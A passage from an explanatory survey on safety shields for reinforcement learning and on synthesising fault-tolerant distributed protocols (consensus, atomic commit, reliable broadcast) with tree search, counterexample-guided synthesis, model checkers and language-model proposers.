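A problem is in NP ∩ coNP if every "yes" or "no" answer has a short proof that a program can check quickly. For the long-run average, the worst-case problem and the combined problem are both in this class, and a polynomial-time method for the first would also give one for the second.

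Combining the goals makes the problem harder when the objective is to reach a target. Pseudo-polynomial time means the running time grows with the values of the numbers, not just with how many digits they have. If the commuter's algorithm counted seconds instead of minutes, the deadline would change from 60 to 3,600, and there could be up to 60 times as many states.

### Shields without a complete model

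All these methods need a model of what the environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main drawback of shields, but argue that it is unavoidable because without a model no one can know which moves are safe. The model can be rough as long as it includes everything that can happen. Including events that can't happen makes the shield more cautious but no less safe.

Building a classical shield requires knowing only which transitions are possible. In the game with states A and B, for example, the winning region is the same whether the environment chooses B half of the time or once in a billion steps. Shields that permit some risk also require the transition probabilities, and researchers have recently looked for ways to learn them.

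In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the possible transitions are known but their probabilities are not. Their shield can be cautious at first and adapts as the probability estimates become more precise. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate safety under the worst probabilities in an uncertainty set learned from samples. In their experiments, the shields guaranteed safety, and the learner recovered a strong return with more samples. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) uses one set of data to propose a new safe region and another to test it, and the shield uses the region only if it passes the test.

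*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) does not require a model of the environment. Its shield uses a learned function, such as a neural network, to predict future costs. It therefore limits the expected cost, which can still allow rare failures, and the limit depends on how accurate the predictions are.

A finite sample may miss a rare transition, so a shield based on samples can offer high confidence but not a guarantee for every scenario. That guarantee requires someone to specify what the environment can do.

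Sometimes that information already exists in a program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes shields from models generated for a family of grid worlds. In one of these worlds, the agent can slip into lava. Without a shield, the learner reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. With shields that limited the risk to 1% or 0.1%, learners earned high rewards early and had only a few violations.

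### Large state spaces and cautious choices

The winning-region algorithm takes little time per state, but the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the system. A maze with 25 food pills has 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations of eaten and uneaten pills for every arrangement of Pac-Man and the ghosts. The pills affect the reward but not the danger, so a shield can ignore them. Jansen and colleagues removed such details from their models, which made them at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

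*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits a model into smaller ones, computes their shields in parallel and passes information between them. In tests, this was more efficient and the shields kept their properties. If every part of a system can affect the safety of every other part, there may be little to remove or split, and so little to save.

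A shield can also reduce performance by replacing unsafe moves with poor ones. Many shields pick a random safe move or follow a fixed backup plan. In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) instead simulate safe continuations and choose among the safe moves by predicted reward. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path, and the safety guarantee stayed the same. However, this method cannot recover the reward from moves that the guarantee rules out, such as the risky move in A.

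Safe moves are harder to compute for distributed protocols, because a basic safety game assumes that the player can observe the whole state. Each machine has only its own starting value and the messages it has received. Whether it can safely decide 0 depends on what the other machines will do with information it lacks. A designer therefore cannot compute one machine's safe moves without considering the rules that the others follow.

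## Why a learned distributed protocol can mix incompatible rules

Hui and colleagues treat protocol design as a two-player game. The protocol player chooses how each machine updates its state in every round. The adversary chooses the scenario, meaning the starting values and which messages are lost. At the end of a run, the protocol player scores +1 if the run violates none of the required properties and −1 otherwise.

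All machines follow the same table of rules. In each round, a machine broadcasts its state and receives a list of states, including its own, with "Lost" in place of any missing message. The table gives the machine's next state for every possible list. The designer supplies the starting states, the possible decisions and the required properties. The machines can also use internal states, such as a and b, which have no meaning until the search gives them one.

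Even when the tables are small, there are too many to try one by one. For three machines, three rounds and two internal states, Hui and colleagues count 54 possible inputs with two possible answers each. That makes 2⁵⁴, or about 18 quadrillion, possible tables.

### Consensus and crash failures

In synchronous consensus, machines exchange messages in rounds of fixed length and must meet three conditions:

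- Agreement: no two working machines decide differently.
- Validity: if all machines start with the same value, they decide on that value.
- Termination: every working machine decides by the last round.

A machine that suffers a crash failure stops for good. Some of its messages may still arrive in the round when it crashes, but none arrive after that.

In the earlier three-machine example, deciding on the smallest known value after one round failed in six scenarios. In one of them, the machines start with 1, 1 and 0, and the third crashes after its message has reached only the first. A second round, in which each machine sends every starting value it knows about, repairs this:

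| Machine | Starting value | Set after round 1 | Decision after one round | Set after round 2 | Decision after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | {0, 1} | 0 | {0, 1} | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | {1} | 1 | {0, 1} | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | crashed | – | – | – |

In the second round, machine 1 passes on the 0, and the survivors agree.

Deciding on the maximum or the majority after one round would not help either. Suppose some one-round rule always worked for three machines, one of which may crash. By validity, the machines decide 1 if they all start with 1. Now change the run one step at a time:

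1. Machine 3 crashes, and its message to machine 1 goes missing. Machine 2 receives the same messages as before, so it still decides 1, and machine 1 must agree.
2. Machine 3's message to machine 2 goes missing too. Machine 1 cannot tell the difference, so both survivors still decide 1.
3. Machine 3 starts with 0 instead of 1. Nobody hears from it, so the decision stays the same.
4. Machine 3's message to machine 1 arrives. Machine 2 cannot tell the difference.
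5. Machine 3's message to machine 2 arrives as well. Machine 1 cannot tell the difference. No messages are missing now, so machine 3 need not have crashed, and it must also decide 1.

Repeating these steps for the other two machines leads to a run in which all three start with 0 and decide 1, which violates validity. *Synchronous agreement*, a chapter of lecture notes on distributed systems, extends this type of argument to f crashes and proves that any protocol needs at least f + 1 rounds if there are at least f + 2 machines. With only f + 1 machines, f rounds are enough, because f crashes leave only one machine running and disagreement requires at least two.

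The FloodSet protocol achieves this bound. In each round, every machine broadcasts its set and adds the values it receives. After f + 1 rounds, it decides on the smallest value in its set. The protocol works because f crashes cannot affect all f + 1 rounds, so at least one round has no crash. In that round, all surviving machines receive the same sets and end up with the same values. Later crashes cannot make the sets differ again because no survivor has anything new to send. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) credits the flooding method to Dolev and Strong.

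To keep the sets different, the adversary must crash a machine in every round. Suppose there are four machines, two of which may crash, and only machine 4 starts with 0. Machine 4 crashes in round 1 after reaching only machine 3. Machine 3 crashes in round 2 after reaching only machine 2. Machine 2 now knows about the 0 and machine 1 does not. The adversary has no crashes left for round 3, so machine 2 passes the 0 to machine 1.

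### One rule for scenarios that look the same

In the three-machine example, machine 2 receives only the list [1, 1, Lost]. The list does not show whether machine 3 started with 0 or 1, or whether machine 3's message reached machine 1. The same list therefore arises in four one-round scenarios, and the table must give the same answer in all of them.

The machines also cannot run a tree search while the protocol is operating, because the search would need information about the whole run, which no single machine has. In Hui and colleagues' system, each machine therefore gives its input to the trained network and takes the most probable answer. If two answers work only in combination, the network must have learned both.

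### Mixing two correct protocols

A consensus problem usually has many correct protocols. One reason is that internal states are interchangeable. With one possible crash and two rounds, these versions of FloodSet are both correct:

| Protocol | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | a if any 0 arrived, otherwise b | decide 0 if any a arrived, otherwise 1 |
| Q | b if any 0 arrived, otherwise a | decide 0 if any b arrived, otherwise 1 |

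A learned protocol can combine the first round of P with the second round of Q. If all three machines start with 0, they all move to a and then decide 1. If they all start with 1, they decide 0.

The mixed protocol still works whenever the starting values differ, because consensus then allows either decision and the survivors always agree. There are 8 combinations of starting values and 19 patterns of message loss (one without a crash, and nine for a crash in each of the two rounds), giving 152 scenarios. The protocol is correct in 114 of them, or 75%.

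Correcting a single rule can make the protocol worse. Suppose training changes the answer to [a, a, a] from 1 to 0, as in protocol P. This fixes the run in which all machines start with 0 and none crashes. But if a machine crashes in round 2 and its message reaches only one of the others, one survivor receives [a, a, a] and decides 0, while the other receives a list with a lost message and still decides 1. The number of correct scenarios falls from 114 to 79. The change helps only if training also changes the answers to the three matching lists with a lost message.

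Hui and colleagues call this mixing of rules from different correct protocols the superposition problem. In one of their examples, the search learns to use *a* as a step toward deciding 0 when every machine starts with 0, and toward deciding 1 when every machine starts with 1. Each solution works on its own, but in later rounds the machines cannot tell the two cases apart.

### How averaging produces a mix

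The freedom to decide either way when the starting values differ also causes superposition. Suppose three machines start with 0, 0 and 1, and machine 1 may crash while sending. Two inputs matter:

- A = [0, 0, 1], which a machine receives if machine 1's message arrives.
- B = [Lost, 0, 1], which a machine receives if it does not.

In this small example, the machines decide after one round, and we consider only three scenarios. If there is no crash, every machine receives A, and either decision is correct. If machine 1's message reaches neither of the others, both receive B, and either decision is correct. But if the message reaches only machine 2, then machine 2 receives A and machine 3 receives B, so their decisions must match.

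The search runs on each scenario separately, and the network then learns from all the results. Suppose 100 training scenarios give these results, with each input counted once per scenario:

| Scenario | Number of times | Probability of deciding 0 after A | Probability of deciding 0 after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | 60 | 60% | – |
| Message reaches neither machine | 30 | – | 30% |
| Message reaches only machine 2 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
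| Weighted average | | 64% | 45% |

The search has found good answers in every row, including matching answers in the last scenario. But a network trained on conflicting targets for the same input learns roughly their average, so its most probable decision is 0 after A and 1 after B. These rules are correct in 90 of the 100 runs and fail whenever the two inputs occur together. Their expected return is 0.8, and their worst-case value is −1.

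Maximising the expected return would have avoided this failure, because deciding 0 after both inputs earns 1. The mistake comes from finding answers for each scenario separately and averaging them, without scoring the resulting table as a whole.

Hui and colleagues place A and B in the first round of a longer protocol and say that both must lead to the same internal state. Consensus does not always require this. If machine 2 moves to a and machine 3 moves to b, both receive [Lost, a, b] in the next round and decide the same way. FloodSet also produces different states after the first round when the starting values are 1, 1 and 0. The answers must match if the machines decide in that round. In larger systems, they must also match if further crashes can keep the survivors' inputs different until the end.

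### Why more simulation does not help

A longer search of each scenario would barely change these averages. When B occurs alone, both decisions always earn +1, so the PUCT rule divides visits between them roughly in proportion to the network's prior. If the prior for deciding 0 is 30%, about 300 of 1,000 visits go to that decision, and the network learns 30% again. A preference that came from the network's random starting weights can therefore persist.

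A longer search might raise the two 90% figures to 100%, since mismatched answers lose there. The average for B would then be 47.5%, so 1 would still be the more probable decision. Sampling more scenarios in the same proportions would not change the averages. With the original figures, the more probable decision would change only if the scenario with both inputs occurred more than half as often as the one with B alone.

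Plain MCTS sometimes finds a correct protocol because its choices happen to match. This becomes less likely as the number of constraints grows. If ten independent pairs of answers had to match and each pair matched half the time, all ten would match in about one run in a thousand. Hui and colleagues report from their training logs that superposition was the main obstacle for plain MCTS and that more training time "does not help much".

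### Strategy fusion and non-locality in bridge

Programs for the card game bridge have related problems. The declarer plays two of the four hands but does not know how the remaining cards are divided between the opponents. Many programs sample possible deals, solve each one as if all the cards were visible, and play the card with the best average result. *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Frank and Basin, 1996) argues that this method must play suboptimally, even with a statistically significant sample of deals, for two reasons now called strategy fusion and non-locality.

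Strategy fusion occurs when the solver chooses different moves in situations that the player cannot tell apart. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives an example in which the declarer has every high spade except the queen. The declarer can avoid losing a trick to the queen by guessing correctly which opponent holds it. The solver sees the queen in every sampled deal, so it always expects to win all four spade tricks. A real declarer has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

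The same error can make an option look worse than it is. Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave (2024), in *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning*, describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the first player can either leave with a payoff of −0.6 or play by making a hidden choice. Playing is worth 0 if both players choose at random. But the solver evaluates the game as if the second player could see the choice and always win, so it values playing at −1 and leaves.

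Non-locality means that the best move in one position depends on what the player would do in another. Cazenave and Ventos illustrate it with three equally likely deals. The opponents, who are assumed to know the deal, can lead the game to position D or E. At E, the declarer can win only in deal 1. At D, the declarer has two options:

| Choice at D | Deals won at D | Deals won if the opponents choose between D and E |
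|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 |
| Right | 2 and 3 | none |

Choosing right looks better at D, but the opponents would then go to D in deal 1 and to E in deals 2 and 3, and the declarer would always lose. Choosing left at D wins deal 1 wherever the opponents go.

The superposition problem resembles strategy fusion because the search picks different answers to B in scenarios that the machine cannot tell apart. It also resembles non-locality because the right answer to B depends on the answer to A.

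The problems differ in where the error arises. In the bridge example, the solver overestimates the value of a position because no real declarer could follow its plan. In the consensus example, the answer for each scenario could belong to a correct protocol, and the error appears only when the network combines the answers. Bridge also has one declarer who remembers everything seen so far, while the machines in a protocol hold different information at the same time.

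A bridge program, unlike a protocol, can tolerate some errors. Long, Sturtevant and colleagues note in *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (2010) that programs using this sampling have often played well in practice despite the method's theoretical flaws.

The remedies in bridge change what the search evaluates. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) reports that sampling solved 66% of a set of bridge problems, while a method designed to handle both difficulties solved over 95%. *Optimizing αμ* (2021) describes a search that evaluates each of the declarer's moves jointly across all possible deals. Cazenave and Ventos's version also keeps several options at each position and lists the deals each one wins. At D it would keep both Left and Right until it could compare them with E.

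### The adversary in the search

Hui and colleagues describe their adversary in two ways. In the main text, it explores at random, and a model checker does the final check. In the appendix, the search chooses message losses to minimise the accumulated reward, using the same rule as the protocol player but without guidance from the network. The two descriptions may refer to different stages, because the program samples training scenarios at random and then explores other message losses within each search. The paper does not explain the difference.

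An adversary inside the search would probably not solve the superposition problem on its own. In the appendix, the search works with the state of the whole run, so its answer to B can depend on the scenario. If the adversary chooses the scenario with both A and B, the search finds matching answers and earns +1. The conflict exists only in the finished table, so the adversary would have to attack that table to expose it.

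### Scoring whole protocols

Another approach builds and scores one complete protocol at a time. *Dora and Dave* (Vaz, Matos and colleagues, 2026) treats protocol design as a one-player game. A program called Dora uses MCTS to add instructions to an algorithm until it is complete. A second program, Dave, then checks the whole algorithm in small systems with different failures, and the reward depends on the result.

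Every instruction therefore belongs to the same candidate as the instructions before it. In the example with A and B, such a search could consider the mixed table, but it would penalize it instead of assembling it from answers that had each received +1.

The disadvantage is that checking so many candidates takes a long time. One problem Vaz and colleagues tested was terminating reliable broadcast, in which all working machines must deliver the same value even if the sender crashes. In synchronous systems, this problem is equivalent to consensus. Dora produced 4,824 algorithms in 24 hours, and six passed the checks. Generating an algorithm took about one second on average, and the result of its check came 106 seconds later.

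## Using a model checker to accept or reject learned protocols

A protocol that mixes two sets of rules can work in most scenarios and earn a high average reward, so the reward alone cannot show whether it is safe. Several systems therefore have a learner propose a complete protocol and a model checker test it in every scenario of a bounded model. If no scenario violates a property, the system accepts the protocol. Otherwise, the checker returns counterexamples, which the learner uses in its next proposal.

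A poor learner slows this process, but the model checker will not accept a protocol that fails within the model. Neural networks have a similar role in game solvers, where a bad guess slows the solver but the proof does not depend on it.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The loop comes from program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes a version in which the programmer writes a specification and a "sketch", a program with some parts left blank. Two SAT solvers, which search for values that make a logical formula true, then alternate. The first fills the blanks so that the program gives the right answer on every input collected so far. The second looks for an input on which the completed program is wrong and adds it to the collection.

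One of their examples finds the rightmost 0 in a binary word and marks its place with a 1, so 0111 becomes 1000. The sketch is

~(x + a) & (x + b)

where ~ flips every bit, & keeps a 1 only where both words have one, and a and b are the blanks. With four-bit words there are 256 pairs of values for a and b. If the first input is 0000, one possible run is:

| Inputs collected | Pairs that fit them | Proposed a and b | Counterexample |
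|---|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 27 | 2 and 1 | 0001 |
| 0000, 0001 | 9 | 4 and 1 | 0011 |
| 0000, 0001, 0011 | 3 | 8 and 1 | 0111 |
| 0000, 0001, 0011, 0111 | 1 | 0 and 1 | none |

The first solver found the answer using only four of the 16 inputs. The second solver provided the guarantee by ruling out an error on all 16. On a larger problem, the synthesizer completed the most complex part of an implementation of AES, a standard cipher, in about an hour.

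In *Program Sketching*, Solar-Lezama (2012) calls the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) and uses a bounded model checker as the second component. In *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures*, Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík adapt CEGIS to concurrent programs, in which several processes share data.

In CEGIS, each counterexample eliminates at least the latest candidate, and the learner never proposes a candidate that fails a stored counterexample, so the loop must stop if there are finitely many candidates. In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) point out that the loop may run forever if there are infinitely many. For finite classes, they proved that the number of counterexamples needed is at least the "teaching dimension", roughly the number of examples a perfect teacher would need to identify the right program. They also found that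 asking the checker for the smallest counterexample, instead of an arbitrary one, does not increase the range of programs the method can synthesize.

A neural network does not satisfy the conditions of this stopping argument. It may still fail a counterexample after training on it, and training that fixes one scenario can break another. A system that learns with a network needs another way to ensure that it eventually tries the right protocol.

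### The GGMS training loop

Hui and colleagues built such a system, called Guided Global Monte Carlo Tree Search (GGMS). Some of the same researchers had already drawn the analogy with AlphaGo Zero in an earlier paper, Hui, Ripberger and colleagues, in *Learning Distributed Protocols with Zero Knowledge*. GGMS trains in episodes, each of which has four steps:

1. Choose 100 scenarios. If an earlier check found failures, each choice has a 70% chance of being one of them. The rest are random scenarios from the current stage of training.
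2. Run a tree search on each scenario. With three machines and three rounds, a search uses 9,000 simulations.
3. Train the network on the search results.
4. Take the network's most probable answer to every input as the protocol, and check it in every scenario that the current stage allows. If any scenarios fail, return them to step 1. If none fail, move to the next stage, or stop if this was the last.

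The emphasis on failures can repair a mixed protocol. In the earlier example with inputs A and B, the network decided 0 after A and 1 after B, which failed only when both inputs occurred in the same run. About 70 of the next 100 scenarios would be copies of that failure, and the other 30 would follow the old proportions. If the search results for each scenario stay the same, the averages change as follows:

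| | Before the check | After the check |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with both inputs | 10 of 100 | 73 of 100 |
| Probability of deciding 0 after A | 64% | 84% |
| Probability of deciding 0 after B | 45% | 83% |

The network now decides 0 after both inputs, which removes the failure. A larger protocol has many such constraints, and fixing one answer may conflict with several others, so GGMS also forces some choices.

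### Freezing answers and backtracking

If two answers to the same input have nearly equal probabilities (both above 20% and at most 10 percentage points apart), GGMS "freezes" one of them, so that every later search must use it. When several inputs qualify, GGMS considers those from the latest round and picks the one with the fewest lost messages. It waits five episodes between freezes so that training can adjust the other answers.

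In the example, the two decisions after B have probabilities of 45% and 55% before the check, just close enough to count as a near tie. The decisions after A, at 64% and 36%, are too far apart. Suppose GGMS freezes B to decide 1 and does not retrain on counterexamples. The search then has to decide 1 after A whenever both inputs occur together. If it does so 90% of the time, the average probability of deciding 0 after A falls to 53%, which is also a near tie.

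If GGMS makes the wrong choice and freezes A to decide 0, the scenario with both inputs can no longer succeed, so its search ends with a reward of −1. GGMS then goes back to the latest frozen answer that the scenario used, which is the one for A, and changes it to decide 1, so the two answers match again. If both answers for A had failed, GGMS would have removed the frozen answer for A and changed the one for B. This is depth-first search, which follows one set of choices as far as it goes, then returns to the most recent choice with an untried alternative.

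Hui and colleagues state a completeness theorem for this search. If a correct protocol exists for the given numbers of machines, rounds, failures and internal states, and the rule for unfreezing answers is accurate, GGMS eventually finds a correct protocol. They argue that there are finitely many tables of rules and that depth-first search can work through all of them.

The assumption about unfreezing matters because unfreezing answers wrongly could discard the only correct protocols, and failing to unfreeze them when necessary could leave the search stuck. Hui and colleagues give each search enough simulations to explore everything relevant to its scenario, so a negative reward should mean that the frozen answers make success impossible. They describe this test as accurate but hard to scale.

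The test also considers only one scenario at a time, so the frozen answers could leave each scenario solvable separately but rule out every table that solves them all. This is the superposition problem again. GGMS would detect it only after freezing more answers, and it freezes an answer only when there is a near tie. The short proof does not address this case.

The theorem also doesn't limit how long the search can take. At a million tables per second, working through the 2⁵⁴ tables for three machines and three rounds would take about 570 years. In practice, GGMS depends on the tree search to suggest good choices and to spread the effects of each one.

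### A curriculum that starts with the last round

GGMS reduces the number of near ties by controlling what it trains on first. It begins by freezing every answer along one successful run. In a two-round consensus protocol, for example, it might take the run in which all three machines start with 0, and freeze the answer to [0, 0, 0] as a and the answer to [a, a, a] as "decide 0". This fixes the meaning of a and prevents the confusion between protocols P and Q described in the previous section.

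Hui and colleagues proved that this first step leaves at least one correct protocol available if the run permits only one decision and supplies only one frozen answer per machine and round. If a correct protocol uses b where the frozen run uses a, swapping a and b throughout gives another correct protocol that fits the run.

Training then goes through these stages:

1. Messages can go missing only in the last round, and the starting values allow only one decision.
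2. Messages can also go missing in the round before that, then in the one before that, and so on back to the first.
3. The starting values can be anything.

In consensus, the early stages use only runs in which all machines start with the same value. Scenarios with mixed starting values come last. These scenarios allow either decision and caused the conflict over A and B. By the time they appear, the network's answers for the later rounds have usually stabilized, and the search can build on them.

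The final check covers every scenario that the permitted crashes can cause. With four machines, up to three crashes, and four rounds, there are about 1.5 million such scenarios, counted as in the previous section. The check is not the slowest part of GGMS, because it runs once for every 100 tree searches and uses several processor cores in parallel.

### Results on consensus and atomic commit

Hui and colleagues tested GGMS on consensus and on atomic commit, in which machines decide together whether to make a change permanent. Each machine starts with a vote to commit or abort, and all machines must reach the same decision. They must abort if any machine votes to abort. If all vote to commit, they must commit unless a message goes missing, in which case either decision is acceptable.

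They compared three methods: plain MCTS, MCTS with freezing and backtracking, and GGMS, which adds the curriculum. Each method had ten runs per setting, and each setting had one more round than permitted crashes. The time limit was one day for two machines, two days for three, and four days for four. The table gives the share of runs that found a correct protocol and the average time of GGMS's successful runs.

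| Problem | Machines | Crashes | MCTS | MCTS with depth-first search | GGMS | GGMS time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic commit | 2 | 1 | 50% | 60% | 100% | 15 |
| Atomic commit | 3 | 2 | 0% | 40% | 60% | 813 |
| Atomic commit | 4 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 100% | 413 |
| Atomic commit | 4 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 70% | 754 |
| Consensus | 2 | 1 | 90% | 90% | 100% | 8 |
| Consensus | 3 | 2 | 80% | 80% | 100% | 118 |
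| Consensus | 4 | 1 | 80% | 70% | 100% | 268 |
| Consensus | 4 | 2 | 30% | 40% | 90% | 717 |
| Consensus | 4 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3,358 |

GGMS had the highest success rate in every setting, but some of the comparisons are weaker than they look. Hui and colleagues did not test the other two methods on larger settings once those methods had a low success rate, so some of the zeros, perhaps including those for four machines and three crashes, may represent untested settings. With ten runs each, the difference between 40% and 60% for atomic commit with three machines could easily be due to chance. The difference between 20% and 100% with four machines and one crash is much less likely to be due to chance.

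Freezing and backtracking alone made little difference to most success rates. According to Hui and colleagues, this method lost a lot of time when it froze a wrong answer and had to undo it. Most of the improvement appeared when they added the curriculum. They do not report whether all three methods retrained on counterexamples, so the table cannot show how much that step contributed.

Running times grew quickly. GGMS took 56 hours on average for four machines with three crashes, and its slowest run finished about an hour before the four-day limit. The program was mostly single-threaded Python, so a better implementation would be faster, but Hui and colleagues expect the growth to remain exponential. They guess that the method might reach eight to ten machines for some protocols, but probably not 100.

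When Hui and colleagues replaced their transformer with a simpler network, the success rate on consensus with three machines fell from 100% to 20%. Protocols learned with either network would have had to pass the same final check.

### The atomic commit protocol

For consensus, GGMS found protocols similar to FloodSet. For atomic commit with one permitted crash, it found this two-round protocol:

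1. In the first round, every machine broadcasts its vote. A machine moves to state a if it receives a vote to commit from every machine, and to state b otherwise.
2. In the second round, every machine broadcasts its state. A machine decides to commit if every state it receives is a, and to abort otherwise.

The protocol treats a lost message as a vote to abort in the first round and ignores a lost message in the second. If any machine votes to abort, every other machine either receives that vote or notices that it is missing, so all of them move to b and abort. If all vote to commit and a machine crashes in the first round, some survivors may be in a and others in b. But no machine can then crash in the second round, so the survivors receive the same states and make the same decision. If the crash happens in the second round, every machine is already in a, and the survivors commit.

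Hui and colleagues believe that this protocol, though simple, is new. Most earlier work on atomic commit assumed asynchronous networks, so there was no standard answer to copy. They also gave both problems to two language models, GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each model recognised consensus and returned FloodSet at once. On atomic commit, each sometimes succeeded immediately and sometimes needed several attempts, and a person found a counterexample after each failure. Those models are now several versions old, so the trial is weak evidence of what current ones can do.

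### Dora and Dave

GGMS trains a neural network that answers one input at a time. Dora, a program from Vaz and colleagues, builds whole algorithms without a neural network. It chooses actions from a fixed grammar and learns only from the statistics in its search tree, which start empty for each problem.

An algorithm has a section for starting a broadcast, another for receiving a message and, in synchronous systems, a third for a timeout. Each action combines a condition with an instruction. The condition is always true or requires a minimum number of matching messages. The instruction is to send a message to all machines, send a message to all machines except the sender, deliver a value, or end the section. For the hardest problems, the different thresholds and message types give 95 possible actions, and an algorithm can contain up to eight of them. Twelve hand-written rules exclude pointless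 choices, such as repeating an action within a section.

Dave's checks use SPIN, a widely used model checker, usually on systems of three and four machines. The rewards are:

- A correct algorithm receives minus its cost, which is higher if it sends more messages or waits for more of them.
- An incorrect algorithm receives −40 for each property it violates.
- A property that SPIN cannot settle within a minute counts for −20.

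Vaz and colleagues set the penalty for a violation at 40 so that no incorrect algorithm could outscore a correct one. In their worked example, an action that waits for a message from every machine and then sends to all machines has a penalty of 4.75. Eight of these actions would total 38, which is still less than the penalty for one violation. An algorithm with one unsettled property could outscore a correct one with a very large total penalty, but Dora never accepts it. Dora blocks every incorrect or unsettled algorithm so that no later search can produce it again.

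The penalty can be this small because the checker catches every violation in its model. A learner rewarded on individual runs may need a far larger penalty to deter rare faults, as in the earlier shortcut example. Dora's reward applies to the whole algorithm, so one bad scenario always lowers it by at least 40.

Vaz and colleagues compared Dora with RBLearner, an earlier reinforcement learner for reliable broadcast, and with several altered versions of Dora. Each had an hour per run and five runs. The task was terminating reliable broadcast without failures, on systems of three and four machines. The average results were:

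| Method | Generators | Correct algorithms | Incorrect attempts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RBLearner | 1 | 4 | 129 | 3% |
| Dora, one generator | 1 | 13 | 60 | 18% |
| Random search | 12 | 15 | 1,020 | 1% |
| Cheapest action first | 12 | 0 | 498 | 0% |
| Dora, same penalty for any error | 12 | 65 | 391 | 14% |
| Dora | 12 | 72 | 356 | 17% |

Dora found 18 times as many correct algorithms as RBLearner, but it ran 12 generators in parallel while RBLearner ran one. With one generator each, Dora found about three times as many. Random search is a useful baseline because it also had 12 generators, and Dora found almost five times as many correct algorithms as random search with less than half as many attempts. The share of Dora's attempts that were correct was about the same with one generator as with 12, so the extra generators mainly increased the number of attempts.

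The graded penalty contributed less. It penalizes an algorithm with three faults more than an algorithm with one, which is closer to correct, but the average rose only from 65 to 72, and both figures varied by about seven between runs.

The comparison also leaves out crashes, which are the main difficulty in fault-tolerant design. In a preliminary test of reliable broadcast with crashes, Dora and the version with a fixed penalty each found an average of three correct algorithms in an hour, while Dora with one generator found none. The main experiments included failures, and correct algorithms became rarer as the problems got harder. Of the attempts at asynchronous reliable broadcast with crashes, 128 of 2,946 were correct, compared with 7 of 6,143 for terminating reliable broadcast when machines may also fail to send or receive individual messages.

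In the best algorithm for terminating reliable broadcast with crashes, the sender sends its value to everyone. A machine that receives the value forwards it to everyone before delivering it. A machine that receives nothing before the timeout delivers "sender faulty". A working machine that delivers the value has already forwarded it, so every other working machine receives it before the timeout. Each machine needs only one incoming message, while the number of messages needed by the two human-designed algorithms in the comparison can grow with the size of the system.

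### The checker as a filter and as a reward

A model checker used as a filter determines whether the system outputs a finished protocol. A checker used only to shape the reward influences which protocols the learner tends to produce, but those protocols may still be faulty. Hui and colleagues contrast GGMS with earlier multi-agent learning systems that use checks only to shape the reward and typically judge correctness on sampled runs or particular scenarios.

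Dora uses its checker both as a reward and as a filter, so its results show how much each contributes. The reward raised the share of correct attempts from 1% under random search to 17%. That is a large improvement for a search, but 83% of attempts were still wrong. In the 24-hour run on terminating reliable broadcast with crashes, more than 99.8% were wrong, so without the filter, a user picking an algorithm at random would almost certainly have chosen a faulty one.

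In GGMS, each search gets a reward of +1 or −1 from its own simulated runs, and the model checker affects training only by choosing which scenarios to repeat. Poor choices would make training take longer, but the final check would be just as strict.

A filter can also leave the user without a protocol, as happened in four of GGMS's ten runs on atomic commit with three machines. A system that only shaped the reward would have returned its best attempt in those runs, but returning nothing is better than returning a faulty protocol when a property must hold in every scenario.

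The other drawback is the computation required. Checking took up 88% of the computing resources in the experiments with Dora. Checking fewer candidates would use less computation, but the learner would get less information about its mistakes.

### Language models as the proposer

More recent systems use a large language model to propose the protocol. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the loop to groups of AI agents that share files and other resources. A language model reads a description of the task and writes a protocol that sets who may send which messages and who may lock which resource. TLC, a model checker, then explores every order of events and every choice the agents could make, within limits on how many messages can wait in a queue. If TLC finds a deadlock or another violation, the language model receives the sequence of events that caused it and edits the protocol.

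In one task, seven agents wrote a long survey paper together. The first protocol could deadlock because a coordinating agent could finish while another was still revising its part, leaving three more agents waiting. After two repairs, TLC explored 7.7 million states without finding a violation. Across 48 tasks, 30 protocols passed at the first attempt, and the other 18 needed 29 repairs in total, at most four each. Every check took less than a minute.

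This loop involves no training. The language model reads each counterexample as a bug report, which may explain why a few are enough, while GGMS runs thousands of simulations on each scenario it revisits. The comparison is loose because the language model also starts with knowledge of existing protocols, and GGMS does not.

When Xia and colleagues ran the protocols with real agents, verified versions reduced the share of runs that got stuck from 31.1% to 14.1%. Some runs still got stuck, partly because the agents followed the protocol from written instructions and could take steps in the wrong order.

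In *The End of Consensus Research?* (Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent designed a consensus protocol for databases with copies in several parts of the world. It spent 20 rounds proposing designs, measuring their delays and testing whether they recovered from crashes. Only the final design went to the proof checker Lean, which accepted a proof that the modelled protocol is safe in every run. On average, the protocol was 12% faster than the best alternative when half of the operations were writes, and 33% faster when 5% were.

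These steps are ordered by cost. The process took about 24 hours and cost an estimated $199, and the proof used 91% of the language model's tokens. Proving every candidate would have cost far more. The risk of this order is that a long search ends with a design that is fast but impossible to prove safe.

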